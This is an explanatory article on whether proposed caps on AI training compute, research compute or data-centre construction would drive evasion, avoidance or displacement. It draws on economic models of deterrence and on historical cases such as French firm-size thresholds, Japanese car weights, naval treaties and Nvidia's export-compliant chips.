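# Whether caps on AI computing or deployment lead to evasion and covert activity

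## What a cap on AI is, and the argument that caps backfire

A cap on artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit, set by law or agreement, on the computing power any developer may put into AI systems or on the release and use of those systems. Researchers, company heads and members of the US Congress proposed several such caps in 2025 and 2026. Some of them fear that AI systems will soon become too capable for anyone to control, while others want to protect electricity customers, workers or the environment. Critics expect caps to backfire, with less careful people continuing the activity in secret or in countries without a cap. Their argument rests largely on the history of price controls and prohibitions, which have often produced black markets.

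### Compute, training and deployment

Most proposed caps apply to *compute*, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal study, describes as an umbrella term. In debates over caps, it means the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, or the chips that supply that power. Computing work is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Stocks of chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents. A stock of 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same computing power as 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whatever chips it contains.

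Training is how a developer produces a model. Software feeds the model vast amounts of text or other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model, which chips in a data centre do whenever a customer asks a chatbot a question. The same chips can often do both.

Companies also use their own models in-house, both before and after public release. This is called internal deployment. For example, an engineer might have an unreleased model write code for its successor. A ban on public release would not stop this unless it also covered internal use. The distinction matters more now that AI companies use their models to speed up AI research. Several of the proposals below target recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models.

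Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is a practical target for limits because authorities can detect, withhold and count chips far more easily than data or algorithms, and because very few firms make them. They also warned that badly scoped limits carry risks, including intrusions on privacy and a concentration of power.

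### Ceilings, thresholds and export controls

A threshold is a level above which extra duties apply. A developer may cross a threshold if it performs those duties, but crossing a cap breaks the rule. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the two best-known laws that mention FLOP, both use thresholds, and neither limits how large a model may be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would cap training. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

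| Size of training run | Source of the line | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | Developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | Prohibition |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of "systemic risk"; developer must test the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft |
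| 10^26 FLOP | California's Act | Developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework |

The treaty would prohibit training a model with a tenth or more of the compute at which the EU's extra duties begin. Some models that people already use took more than that to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both models under the treaty, but nobody could train another with that much compute.

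US export controls on AI chips fit neither description. They use licences to limit who may buy the chips, but do not limit how many chips Nvidia makes or how large a model an American company trains. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by that month. For a Chinese company without a licence, the controls are like a ban, but worldwide they mostly change where the chips go. Evidence from export controls therefore shows how buyers behave when they cannot get what they want, but is weaker evidence of what would happen if governments limited the total supply.

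### The proposals and their status in December 2026

Scher and colleagues pair their cap on training runs with a cap on clusters, meaning groups of chips that work together. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and perhaps half of that is useful work in practice, so an unmonitored cluster of 16 would deliver about 8 × 10^15 FLOP a second. At that rate, its owner would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, and about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level that the treaty prohibits.

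The United States and China would lead the coalition behind the treaty. Because neither trusts the other, the treaty depends heavily on verification, which means checking that each party complies. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, authorities would track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would have physical access to the sites. The treaty would also prohibit some research on algorithms, since better algorithms can achieve the same capability with less compute.

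*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an earlier draft along similar lines, using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their newer text does not exist and suggest proceeding in stages, starting with transparency measures. The United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit compute. Dario Amodei (2026) applauded the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

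A research-compute cap limits the compute a company may spend on developing AI, as distinct from serving customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes one version, made up of two minimums. A company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, and publish the results and most of the code from that research. That leaves about 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the split. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because otherwise work counted as serving customers could contribute to AI development.

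Since the rule is a percentage, a company that doubled its stock of chips would double its research allowance. The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would stay fixed until the parties changed it. The group also describes a stopgap in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers, which amounts to a pause in training.

This remains a think tank's proposal. Eli Lifland of the same group restated the preference for limits on research compute on 1 December 2026, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, favours a conditional rule. If automated AI research passed a threshold of severe risk, incentives would move compute from that research to uses such as serving customers and building applications. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico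 report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Such requirements are the kind that go with a threshold, and they would not cap research.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes a waiting period. A company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model (one of the most advanced) could not use it to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the period substantially. The AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter version in August, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

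Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November 2026 as an outline for legislation. Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment in full and dismisses it as wholly inadequate because he wants development to stop. The commitment covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but other internal uses of the new model can begin at once.

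The same essay also covers limits on release or use. Amodei would let the government block a model's commercial release, as well as its training or deployment inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would decide case by case under a defined procedure, so there would be no preset numerical ceiling. Lifland supports this power but expects the judgements to be contentious. At the start of December, this too was a principle for a future law.

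The proposal with the most political support is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress enacted a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the US Senate on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsors the House version, which was introduced on 24 June, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a facility counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models at scale, or if its peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. A builder could therefore avoid the power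 threshold by stopping at 19 megawatts, but the facility could still count because of how it is used.

When the sponsors announced the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance, and most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. Its prospects improved when Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that a group of leading and incoming House Democrats urged passage of the bill on 17 November. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had called for a national moratorium the week before, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

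Passage is still far from certain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 13 states. Majorities favoured tighter limits in nearly all of them, but the report found the new Democratic members divided over policy. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans a rival package that would make developers pay for their own power and disclose their water use, but would not include a freeze (Saxena, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, 3 December 2026). Any bill that has not passed by the time the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

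### Compliance, avoidance, evasion and displacement

People and companies can respond to a limit in several ways, and the case for or against a cap depends on the mix.

Compliance means keeping to the limit as its makers intended. A company complies with the 70% minimum if it moves chips from research to customer use.

Avoidance is a lawful change in behaviour or design that keeps an actor under a limit while defeating some of the limit's purpose. Chinese AI developers, for example, rented restricted chips in data centres outside China. They imported nothing that the export controls covered but still obtained the computing power the controls were meant to deny them. The Commerce Department addressed this loophole with an interim rule on 16 November 2026.

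Evasion means breaking a limit and hiding the breach, and smuggling is the clearest example. Lau and colleagues describe how Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, for suspected smuggling of AI chips. On 23 November 2026 the department added the company to its Entity List, which restricts sales of US technology to listed firms.

Displacement happens when the limited activity moves to a place, actor or input that the limit does not cover. If the Sanders bill passed and an American company built its next data centre in Canada, the construction would have moved without anybody breaking the law. Displacement can also be avoidance or evasion, because those terms describe whether an act is legal, not where, by whom or with what it is done. Chinese developers who rented chips abroad, for example, both avoided the controls and displaced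 their computing.

Covert activity is anything a firm, person or state conceals from the authority that enforces the limit. It need not be illegal. A state that never signed the treaty would not violate it by training a large model at a secret site, but the training would still be exactly what the treaty's inspectors were trying to detect.

### The argument in four premises

A cap backfires if it raises total risk. Some cheating does not show that a cap backfires, just as some tax fraud does not show that a tax raises no money. The full argument needs four premises.

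1. **The cap binds and leaves a motive to exceed it.** A ceiling binds only if somebody would otherwise go above it. Economists express the strength of the motive as a shadow price: what one more unit beyond the cap would be worth to a regulated party, above its ordinary cost. Suppose an hour on a chip rents for $3 and the research it permits is worth $10 to the company. The shadow price is then $7. Where nobody wants to reach the ceiling, the shadow price is zero and nobody has a reason to hide anything.

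2. **Enough actors can respond at bearable cost.** A secret training project needs chips, electricity, skilled people and their silence, while a company that moves abroad needs a willing host. Scher and colleagues think these demands are heavy, because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips and perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. They also cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third every year, which would make hiding cheaper the longer a cap lasted.

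3. **What they do is large and hard to detect.** The detection rate is the share of violations that authorities or journalists discover. Nobody can observe it directly, since the undiscovered violations are missing from every count. Displaced activity needs no secrecy at all. It may take place in full view, in a country where the enforcing authority has no power to stop it.

4. **It is more dangerous than what it replaces.** The hidden or relocated work has to add more risk than the cap removed. If risk rose in proportion to compute, a secret project a hundredth the size of the research that a cap had stopped would need to be over a hundred times as dangerous per unit of compute.

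If only the first three premises hold, some activity escapes the cap, and the cap may be expensive and unfair to those who obey it, but it can still lower total risk.

In March 2023, an open letter with some 31,000 signatures asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Opponents of a pause predicted that year that illegal laboratories would train models remotely on chips in other countries, that the least cautious researchers would leave for places without a pause, and that legal companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

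More recent critics tend to rely on displacement and say less about secrecy. In the Los Angeles Times report, Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium on data centres would amount to a "surrender flag" to China. Amodei supports slowing down but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, object to the Sanders bill on other grounds. They argue that developers learn to make AI safer by building and releasing it, so a halt would stop that learning along with the risk. This objection would apply even if everyone obeyed the cap.

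Scher and colleagues dispute the second and third premises because they believe a determined coalition could find large clusters of chips. The AI Futures Project questions whether a purely American limit would help China much. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones and steal American algorithms and models, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to make the danger from China manageable, and does not consider that danger a strong objection to a pause. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could still fail, including through secret state-backed projects inside countries that have signed it.

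## Why a limit that binds creates a motive to get round it

The backfire argument assumes that a cap leaves somebody wanting more than it allows. Sastry and colleagues, who support governing AI through compute, expected people to try to get round compute limits, especially those that sharply reduce their access to chips. How hard people would try depends on what the extra compute is worth to them and what they would lose if caught.

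### When a cap binds

In a hypothetical market for compute, users put the first units to their best uses, so each further unit is worth a little less. With Q units in use, one more is worth 10 − Q/10, and each unit costs 2 to supply. Without a cap, use grows to 80 units, where another unit is worth only what it costs.

A cap of 100 would not bind, so its shadow price would be zero. A cap of 40 would bind, and its shadow price would be 4, because one more unit would be worth 6 and cost 2. *Optimization with an equality constraint*, a university tutorial, shows that the shadow price is the rate at which the best attainable result improves as the limit loosens. Here the net gain from Q units is 8Q − Q²/20, which grows at a rate of 4 per unit when Q is 40.

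*The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* stresses that a shadow price already allows for ordinary costs. With a shadow price of 4, a user could therefore spend up to 4 on concealment, bribes and expected fines, on top of the usual 2, and still break even. The motive weakens as extra use grows, because the sixtieth unit would bring a net gain of 2 and the eightieth would bring none.

### Price ceilings and quantity caps

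Much of the evidence critics cite comes from price controls, which create a different motive. Suppose only 40 units exist and the law fixes the price at 3. Buyers want 70 units at that price, so many go without, and some of them would pay 6 or more. If a seller secretly charges one of these buyers 5, the seller gets 2 more than the legal price and the buyer still pays less than the unit is worth to them. Both gain from hiding the deal, so neither has a reason to report the other.

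In Econlib's article on price controls, the economist Hugh Rockoff gives the example of a tenant who bribes the superintendent of a rent-controlled building. He adds that black-market prices can exceed the free-market price, because the buyers are unusually desperate and the sellers charge for the risk of punishment.

Under a cap of 40 units with no limit on price, the price rises openly from 2 to 6. Anyone willing to pay 6 can buy legally, so buyer and seller gain nothing by trading a permitted unit in secret. The permit holders earn a scarcity value of 4 on each unit, or 160 in total, unless the government auctions the permits and collects that money. People still have a motive to supply or use a forty-first unit. For AI, that means obtaining an undeclared chip or using a declared one for undeclared work. Permit holders lose money when illegal supply pushes the price down, so they have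 a reason to report other people's breaches, even though each would gain from breaching the cap itself.

A wage ceiling is a price ceiling on labour, with the employer as the buyer. During the Second World War, American employers who could not legally raise wages attracted workers with pensions, medical insurance and paid holidays. According to *Compensation from World War II through the Great Society* (2003), a history from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, these benefits did not violate the ceiling because employers did not pay them in cash. Employers were avoiding the ceiling legally, so they did not have to hide what they were doing. According to the same history, the wartime government, which had banned the manufacture of cars and refrigerators for consumers, found output easier to control than wages.

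The AI proposals are mostly quantity caps, so the record of price controls is an imperfect guide to them. They also lack a market in permits. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a company that had used up its research allowance could not buy more from another company, so the shadow price would differ between companies and be highest where research was going best.

### What it takes to deter a breach

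The standard economic account of rule-breaking comes from a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. Somebody who cares only about the average outcome will therefore break a rule when g is greater than p × F, where g is the gain from breaking it, p the chance of detection and F the fine.

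In the invented market, the gain from the first unit above the cap is 4. If authorities detect 25% of violations, the fine must exceed 16 per unit (4 ÷ 0.25) to deter violations entirely. If concealment costs 1.5 per unit, the gain falls to 2.5 and a fine above 10 is enough. A lower fine still reduces illegal use. With free concealment, a fine of 8 would add an expected 2 to the cost of each illegal unit, and use would settle at 60, halfway between the cap and the uncapped level.

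These figures assume that offenders keep the gain when they are caught. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a proposal for auditing outsourced AI training, works out the case in which they lose it. The penalty must then exceed the gain multiplied by (1 − p)/p. At a 25% detection rate, that is three times the gain, or 12 in the invented market. The paper also shows that this multiple falls as the breach grows. If an auditor checks 10 of 200 records at random, the penalty for falsifying one record must be more than 19 times the gain. For ten falsified records, 1.45 times is enough, because the auditor is much more likely to find at least one of them.

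A government that saves money on inspectors may not be able to make up for it with enormous fines, even though the deterrent is p × F. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is extreme. Offenders who like risk also respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, and Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that usually found this pattern. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) adds that some offenders cannot pay large fines at all. For example, a fine of $1 billion deters a start-up with $10 million no more than a fine of $10 million does.

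Large AI companies risk more than a fine. A court could imprison their executives, and a regulator could withdraw their licences or cut off their supply of chips. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes damage to reputation in an illustration based on Indian data-protection law. A company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying. If a breach occurs and the regulator punishes it, the company pays a fine of 2.5 billion and loses another 1 billion through damage to its reputation. A 3% chance of both happening is enough to make compliance the better choice. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a large company can have good reason to obey a weakly enforced rule.

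A large company also needs many employees to keep its secret, and any of them could report it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War, thought big industrial firms were relatively easy to control because their administrators were willing to shift their allegiance to the government. Rockoff thinks Galbraith overstated these firms' power over their markets, and notes that demand moved to goods outside the controls.

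Many people also obey rules they think legitimate, even when breaking them would benefit them. In Becker's model, greater respect for the law lowers the number of offences at any given penalty. Rockoff notes that patriotism can limit evasion in wartime. AI researchers might similarly support a cap they believed was preventing a catastrophe, but probably not one they thought protected their competitors.

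However, less scrupulous developers may replace respectable companies. Becker and colleagues describe how, after the United States prohibited alcohol, most legal producers left the business and others who were better at evading or bribing the police took over. The same could happen in AI only if the less scrupulous developers could obtain enough chips and skilled people.

No court can fine a state for breaking a treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that could secretly advance its AI while a rival kept to an agreement. If the rival discovers the programme in time, the country gets a contested outcome instead of a chance at a clear victory. In the paper's example, a 32% chance of timely detection makes cheating no more attractive than cooperation. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so verification that deters a calculating government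 may do little to stop a reckless one. Faster detection would help, though its cost could put countries off joining. Even adequate detection does not guarantee cooperation, because each country may still race ahead if it expects the other to.

### Caps compared with taxes and bans

A government could also discourage the use of compute with a tax. In the invented market, a tax of 4 per unit would raise the cost to 6 and reduce use to 40, as the cap does. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the two methods have the same effect when the government knows all the costs and benefits, but different effects when it does not.

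Suppose compute turns out to be worth 2 more per unit than officials expected. Under the tax, use rises to 60, but the saving from evasion is still 4 per unit. Under the cap, use stays at 40 and the shadow price rises from 4 to 6, so the fine needed to deter evasion rises from 16 to 24. A cap therefore keeps the quantity certain but leaves the motive for evasion uncertain, and a tax does the reverse.

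Weitzman expressed the advantage of setting a price over setting a quantity as σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²). σ² measures uncertainty about the marginal cost of control, C″ is how fast that cost rises, and B″, which is negative, is how fast the marginal benefit changes. Setting a quantity works better when the benefits curve more sharply than the costs. One of his examples is pollution near the level that makes a river unfit for swimming, where a small miscalculation does a lot of damage.

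This supports a cap on AI if danger rises steeply at a particular level of compute, as some supporters of a cap believe. If nobody knows where that level is, fixing the quantity of compute has less of an advantage, because expected danger rises more gradually when averaged over the possible levels.

Becker and colleagues criticise Weitzman's article for largely leaving out the cost of enforcement. They studied complete prohibition, using illegal drugs as their main example. Enforcement makes illegal supply more expensive, because the price has to cover concealment, confiscated goods and punishment. The effect on consumption and spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in consumption when the price rises by 1%. Most estimates for drugs are around −0.5. If enforcement raises the price by 10%, consumption falls by about 5%, but total spending rises by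 about 5%. More money and labour then go into the illegal trade even though it sells less.

In the invented market, if a total ban raised the cost of supply from 2 to 5, use would fall from 80 units to 50, but spending would rise from 160 to 250. If tougher enforcement then pushed the cost to 8, use would fall to 20 and spending would return to 160. Spending on the black market can therefore grow even when use falls a lot.

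Becker and colleagues conclude that a tax can reduce consumption by more than the best-designed ban. Illegal producers lose their customers once the government makes untaxed supply more expensive than taxed supply. They also find that when the elasticity of demand is −0.5, prohibition is worthwhile only if the harm to others is more than twice what users would pay. Anyone who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction would think the harm easily exceeds that threshold. A cap also differs from the ban in their model because some legal supply continues, so many buyers never need the illegal market.

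A physical limit can be easier to enforce than a tax. Becker and colleagues cite the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, who argue that finding a banned good is itself evidence of a crime, whereas proving that somebody has not paid a tax can be harder. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, inspectors who found 50 H100s in an unmonitored warehouse would not need to prove what anybody had used them for.

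### What would make extra AI compute worth hiding

No government has yet capped research compute, so nobody has observed its shadow price. Rental prices give some idea of how much companies value chips. Renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour in April 2026, up 48% in two months, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free up chips for other products. By October, rents for Nvidia's H200 had risen 160% since January, according to an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

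High rents strengthen the motive to break a cap on the total number of chips, because each extra chip would earn more. They can weaken the motive to break a cap on research compute, because a company that secretly moves a chip from customers to research loses what the customers would have paid. If a chip is worth $10 an hour in research and the price customers pay for it rises from $4 to $8 an hour, the shadow price of the cap falls from $6 to $2.

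A cap may also fail to bind because chips are already scarce. The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reported in August 2026 that the research firm TrendForce expected memory chips, which AI servers need, to stay in short supply through 2027. A cap above what factories could deliver would create no motive for evasion until supply reached the cap. But the draft treaty's limit on training runs would bind immediately, since developers have already trained models above it.

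Companies' motive to evade a compute cap depends largely on whether they can replace compute with research labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used limited data to estimate how easily AI companies can do this. In its main model they can do so easily, but in an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they can hardly do so at all. If labour can replace compute, companies have little reason to cheat, but the cap also does little to slow them. If it cannot, the cap slows research considerably and extra compute becomes very valuable, so companies have more reason to cheat.

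The motive could also grow over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that if AI agents can do only some parts of research, a shortage of human researchers lowers the value of the compute that runs those agents. As agents take over the remaining parts, the shortage matters less and each hour of compute produces more research. Companies that found a cap easy to accept in its first year might be much more tempted to break it a few years later.

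Small breaches of a cap may bring little benefit, at least in research on algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and calculated how many would have been possible under caps of different sizes. Doubling a cap would have allowed relatively few more. The count does not measure how much each innovation mattered, but it suggests that a secret project would need several times the permitted compute to gain much from cheating. A project of that size would be harder to hide.

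## Lawful redesign to stay under a limit

A company can avoid a limit legally and without secrecy by redesigning a product, a workforce or a training run so that what the authorities measure stays within the limit. Officials can usually see this happening and rewrite the rule, but they cannot respond to a breach they have not discovered.

### Why a line produces a cluster

Suppose a rule costs a firm €50,000 a year once it has 50 employees. A firm that would otherwise have 52 may well stay at 49, because three more workers would not earn it €50,000, but a firm that would otherwise have 200 will not shrink to 49 to save the same amount. The rule therefore leaves more firms just below the line and fewer just above it than there would otherwise be, a pattern economists call bunching.

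Researchers measure this clustering by counting the firms at each size, fitting a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, and using the curve to estimate how many firms would be near the threshold without the rule. If the curve predicts 100 firms with 49 employees and the records show 250, the excess is 150. The method assumes that nothing besides the rule affects the number of firms at that point. Because it relies on recorded sizes, it also can't distinguish firms that stayed small from firms that lied about their size.

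Even when everyone complies, a cap produces a cluster of training runs just below it. If a treaty prohibited runs of 10^24 FLOP or more, developers who wanted larger runs would stop just short of that figure, as the treaty's drafters intended. Stopping there would be avoidance only if the developers recovered some of the lost capability by other means.

### French firms with 49 employees

French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council (an elected body of staff representatives), form a health and safety committee and share profits with their staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) estimates what these duties cost, using the cluster of companies with just under 50 employees.

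The study used tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007 and focused on about 200,000 manufacturers. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by a roughly constant percentage for each 1% increase in size. In France, there were unusually many firms just below 50 employees, and the number dropped sharply at 50. The power law resumed at about 59 employees, but at a lower level. Firms also seemed to stay just below 50. About 12% of those with 49 employees reported the same number two years in a row, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

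From this pattern, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. Their model produced a fixed saving that offset much of this cost for firms near the threshold. A firm with 50 employees lost only about a fifth of one average wage in total, so a fairly small penalty can produce a conspicuous cluster of firms just below the threshold. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

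These estimates assume that the firms in the cluster really chose to stay small. Garicano and colleagues considered false reporting but thought it could not explain much of the cluster. Employers who lied risked heavy fines and prison, and the state had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Annual hours per worker also rose by about 3.6% just below the line, which suggests that some firms were getting more work from their existing staff instead of hiring.

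However, employers reported the headcount in the tax records themselves. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated it from social security records for 2002 to 2015, which list every employee's job. When they applied the tax form's definition of size to these records, the cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared.

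About half of firms well below the 50-employee line reported fewer employees than the social security records showed, often by only one or two. Near the line, the share rose to about 70%. Firms with 50 or more employees were especially likely to leave out exactly enough to report 49 (one for a firm with 50, two for a firm with 51), and this pattern was still visible more than 20 employees above the line. Careless counting would not produce it. Askenazy and colleagues also checked whether errors in the social security data could have hidden a real cluster. If so, many firms with 48 employees should have appeared to report one too many, but they did not.

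Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, explain that errors in the social security declarations carried heavy fines, whereas the headcount on the tax form did not affect the firm's taxes and inspectors had no reason to check it. That headcount was often the only public information about a firm's size, so unions and employees relied on it when deciding whether to demand a works council, and a false figure could help a firm avoid one. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but not when the actual workforce did.

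Firms that declared 50 or more employees earned about €1,100 less profit per employee than firms that declared 40 to 49, or about €55,000 less per firm. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing. In Becker's terms, a firm gained tens of thousands of euros from a false declaration and faced an expected fine close to zero.

Much of what had looked like lawful avoidance was therefore evasion, but this does not settle what the duties cost. Garicano and colleagues based their cost estimate mainly on the smaller number of firms at all sizes above 50, and they got similar results from social security data. Askenazy and colleagues found slight signs that actual headcounts also changed less near the threshold. But firms that declared 49 employees added actual staff as quickly as firms just above the threshold, which would be unlikely if the duties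 were a large barrier to growth.

A limit on AI training could have the same problem if developers reported their own FLOP. If many reported runs were near 9 × 10^24 FLOP, companies might have trained smaller models, or they might have left some of the computation out of their reports. An authority would need a second record, such as the hours each chip had run, to tell which had happened.

### Cars, cruisers and health insurance

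Avoidance can also work directly against a rule's purpose. Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car gets heavier. A manufacturer whose car is slightly too light for an easier target can qualify by adding weight, so cars cluster at or just above the weight where each easier target begins.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, using government data on 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. More than twice as many versions were at each of the rule's weight steps as at neighbouring weights. When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the clusters moved to them, which is strong evidence that the rule caused the clustering.

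Ito and Sallee estimated that manufacturers had made 10% of the versions heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other road users, and by a rough calculation the extra weight cost about $1 billion a year. The published version, Ito and Sallee (2018), also found that the rules increased vehicle weight. These results show that a badly chosen measure can make part of a problem worse without anybody hiding anything. They do not show that Japan would have used less fuel without the standards, since manufacturers also had to improve fuel economy.

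The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits on cruisers that navies then treated as targets. It restricted battleships and aircraft carriers separately and limited most other large warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. Most existing cruisers were well below the tonnage and gun limits. The five signatories (Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy) then built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because a smaller ship would have been at a disadvantage against a rival ship built to the maximum.

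Designers had to save weight to fit the guns and engines into 10,000 tons, so many early ships had thin armour. The treaty excluded fuel from the official tonnage, so a ship at sea could weigh far more than the limit. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers broke the rule by exceeding 10,000 tons even by the treaty's measure, while their governments declared them compliant. As with the French firms, the official figures did not show which ships exceeded the limit.

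Governments closed part of this gap in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited the total tonnage of cruisers with 8-inch guns for Britain, the United States and Japan. Japan responded with the Mogami class, large cruisers carrying fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest size the treaty allowed on a "light" cruiser. Japan designed the ships so that it could later fit them with the 8-inch guns the treaty ruled out, and it made the change after leaving the treaty system.

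It is hard to tell how much the wage ceilings of the Second World War contributed to the spread of employer health insurance in the United States. Many accounts trace the system to those ceilings because the Stabilization Act of 1942 excluded reasonable insurance and pension benefits from its definition of wages.

Historians disagree about how much of the growth in employer health insurance the wage controls caused. Coverage grew quickly during the war, but group hospital insurance was already spreading in the 1930s, and coverage kept growing rapidly after the controls ended. Unions won a firmer right to bargain over benefits in the late 1940s, and the 1954 tax code confirmed that workers did not owe income tax on their employers' contributions. Wage controls probably sped up a change that had several other causes. There is no sharp threshold around which to measure clustering, so it is difficult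 to estimate how much insurance employers would have offered without the controls.

### Chips designed to the export limits

The clearest AI case comes from US controls on chip exports to China. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

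Nvidia needed to get below only one of the limits. In November 2022 it began selling the A800, a version of its A100 with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reported that the chip was otherwise essentially the same. Nvidia said buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

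The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed in early 2023. Data Center Dynamics cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had cut the connection speed by about half, though the company would not disclose the exact differences. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used it.

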